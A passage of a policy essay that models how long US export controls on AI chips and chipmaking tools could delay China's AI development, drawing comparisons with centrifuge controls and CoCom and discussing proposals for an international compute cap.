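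Finished chips are a much weaker chokepoint. Nobody sells centrifuges on the open market, but Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, and they give off no radiation that border guards could detect. Companies can also rent chips abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the American rules rely on officials to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and prevent remote use. The rules give officials no means of doing any of this.

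China is also much larger than Pakistan or Iran, with far more engineers and money, and a home market big enough to support its own chip industry. In the centrifuge cases, controls delayed countries with good engineers the least, so China's size should help it make its first advanced chips sooner. But its size also raises the number of chips it must make before the controls stop mattering. A few thousand centrifuges were enough for a weapons program, while China would need millions of advanced chips a year to match American companies.

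A closer precedent may be CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) argues that such controls tend to cover more and more goods, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to break ranks, and that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The American chip rules have also grown to cover more goods, though Washington has loosened them at times.

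### A simple model of useful lifetime

Much of this comparison comes down to three quantities. Let R be the number of times by which a country's home supply falls short of its need, g the factor by which home supply grows each year, and n the factor by which the need changes each year. The control stops mattering after

t = ln R ÷ (ln g − ln n) years.

Suppose a state needs 16 times its domestic supply, and that supply doubles every year. If the need stays the same, as it does for a centrifuge program, supply catches up after four years and the control no longer causes a shortage. If better methods also halve the need each year, supply catches up after two years. If the need instead doubles every year, supply never catches up.

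As a rough starting point, R for China is 25, because Huawei's output in 2026 is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in computing power. The growth of home supply is harder to estimate. SMIC's advanced capacity is growing by about a third a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that AI chips have doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. If the computing power from each Chinese wafer also grew at that rate, home supply would nearly double every year. A continued memory shortage would slow this growth.

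The computing power used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The computing power needed to reach a fixed capability has fallen, but estimates of how fast vary widely. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates that it falls by a factor of about three to four a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at 3.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the true factor could be ten or more. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

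The table gives the number of years from 2026 until Chinese supply would be large enough, starting from a 25-fold shortfall.

| Computing power needed | Supply grows 1.5 times a year | Supply doubles each year | Supply triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Falls threefold a year | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Falls tenfold a year | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Falls 60-fold a year | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
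| Grows fivefold a year | Never | Never | Never |

### How uncertain the results are

How long chip controls delay a given AI capability depends more on training methods than on chip production. If training efficiency triples each year, raising the annual growth of China's chip supply from 1.5-fold to threefold shortens the delay by only about eight months.

The 60-fold estimate is the least secure. It tracks the least compute used so far to train a model that reaches each test score, which is a sensible measure for a country trying to catch up. But the figure of 60 depends on weightings that its author chose by judgement. Some of the low-compute models may also have been trained on the outputs of larger ones, and the calculation does not count the compute used to train those larger models. A rate of three or four is better supported, since several methods produce it.

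Even that rate may not hold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the past gain came from two changes. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If progress comes in such jumps, it could be slow for years and then speed up suddenly.

The same paper finds that gains depend on scale. It cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but calculates that the gain might be only 20-fold for very small training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing power, had too little data to test this. If gains depend on scale, controls would last longer against a small group with few chips, but would make little difference to large Chinese companies, which train at a scale where the gains have been large.

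The starting gap of 25 also suits only some purposes. It compares the yearly output of two companies, so it measures how far China is from supplying an AI industry as large as the one Nvidia supplies. RAND points out that a Chinese laboratory can already gather enough chips for one large training run. If the concern is a single model, the control may not be useful for much longer.

"Never" means only that the gap will not close while present trends last. Production forecasts show those trends continuing for the next year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites figures that put Huawei's capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and an expected 2.2 percent in 2027. If these figures are right, Nvidia's capacity is growing about one and a half times as fast as Huawei's, and the gap is still widening. The paper nevertheless argues that there is little evidence,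 historical or current, that a gap caused by export controls will last long, and it may be right about the longer term.

The leaders cannot keep making their training runs five times larger every year. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 calculation that, if trends at the time continued, one leading AI system would cost about 2.2 percent of American GDP by 2032. If need grew only 1.5-fold a year while Chinese supply kept doubling each year, the 25-fold gap would close in about 11 years.

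A large gap in computing power can also mean only a short delay. If efficiency triples and chip supply doubles each year, China could match the AI capabilities of 2026 with home-made chips in less than two years, though the leaders would have moved further ahead by then. The measured gap between the best Chinese and American models is even shorter, partly because Chinese companies also use foreign chips, which this calculation leaves out.

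### What the controls are meant to achieve

A government that wants to keep a lead in AI can expect its controls to remain useful as long as more computing power produces better models and China's supply grows no faster than the leaders' needs. On present trends, controls on chipmaking tools could remain useful into the 2030s, while those on finished chips depend much more on enforcement. Hardware controls alone very likely will not prevent China from developing advanced AI, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues, but a country can keep a lead without preventing its rival's progress.

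If the aim is to gain time for an international agreement, the lifetime is probably shorter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China. They think an American pause without China might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

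Better training methods would erode both limits. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed ceiling. Suppose a model of that size proved dangerous. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable one fell threefold a year, developers could do it within the ceiling after about four years. If it fell 60-fold a year, they could do it after little more than one. Small groups of chips would also become a concern. At the speeds Sastry and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take more than six years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but after two years of threefold gains they could get the same result in about nine months. The draft therefore restricts chips and also research on better training methods. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some such restriction.

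An agreement would also be easier to enforce while few companies make advanced chips. Barnett recommends keeping production concentrated, because governments can track new chips from a few factories much more easily than they can find chips already sold. Controls on chipmaking tools help keep production concentrated as long as they work, but they also give China a stronger reason to build a separate industry. They may also make an agreement harder to reach. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China might see an agreement the same way if it froze China's disadvantage in chips.

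Governments may also want to use controls to learn who has the chips, much as orders for inverters revealed Pakistan's program. Licences identify only the buyers who apply for them, and smuggled chips may leave no formal record. Strictly refusing licences can therefore preserve a lead but leave governments unaware of some of the chips that get through. Barnett suggests building chips that work only if they report their location, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. Neither measure would reveal much about chips that Huawei makes and sells within China.

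Large data centres will be harder to hide than centrifuge plants, even if China makes all its own chips. Governments will probably be able to find the biggest Chinese sites long after they can no longer learn anything from export licences, though they may already be losing track of the smaller ones.
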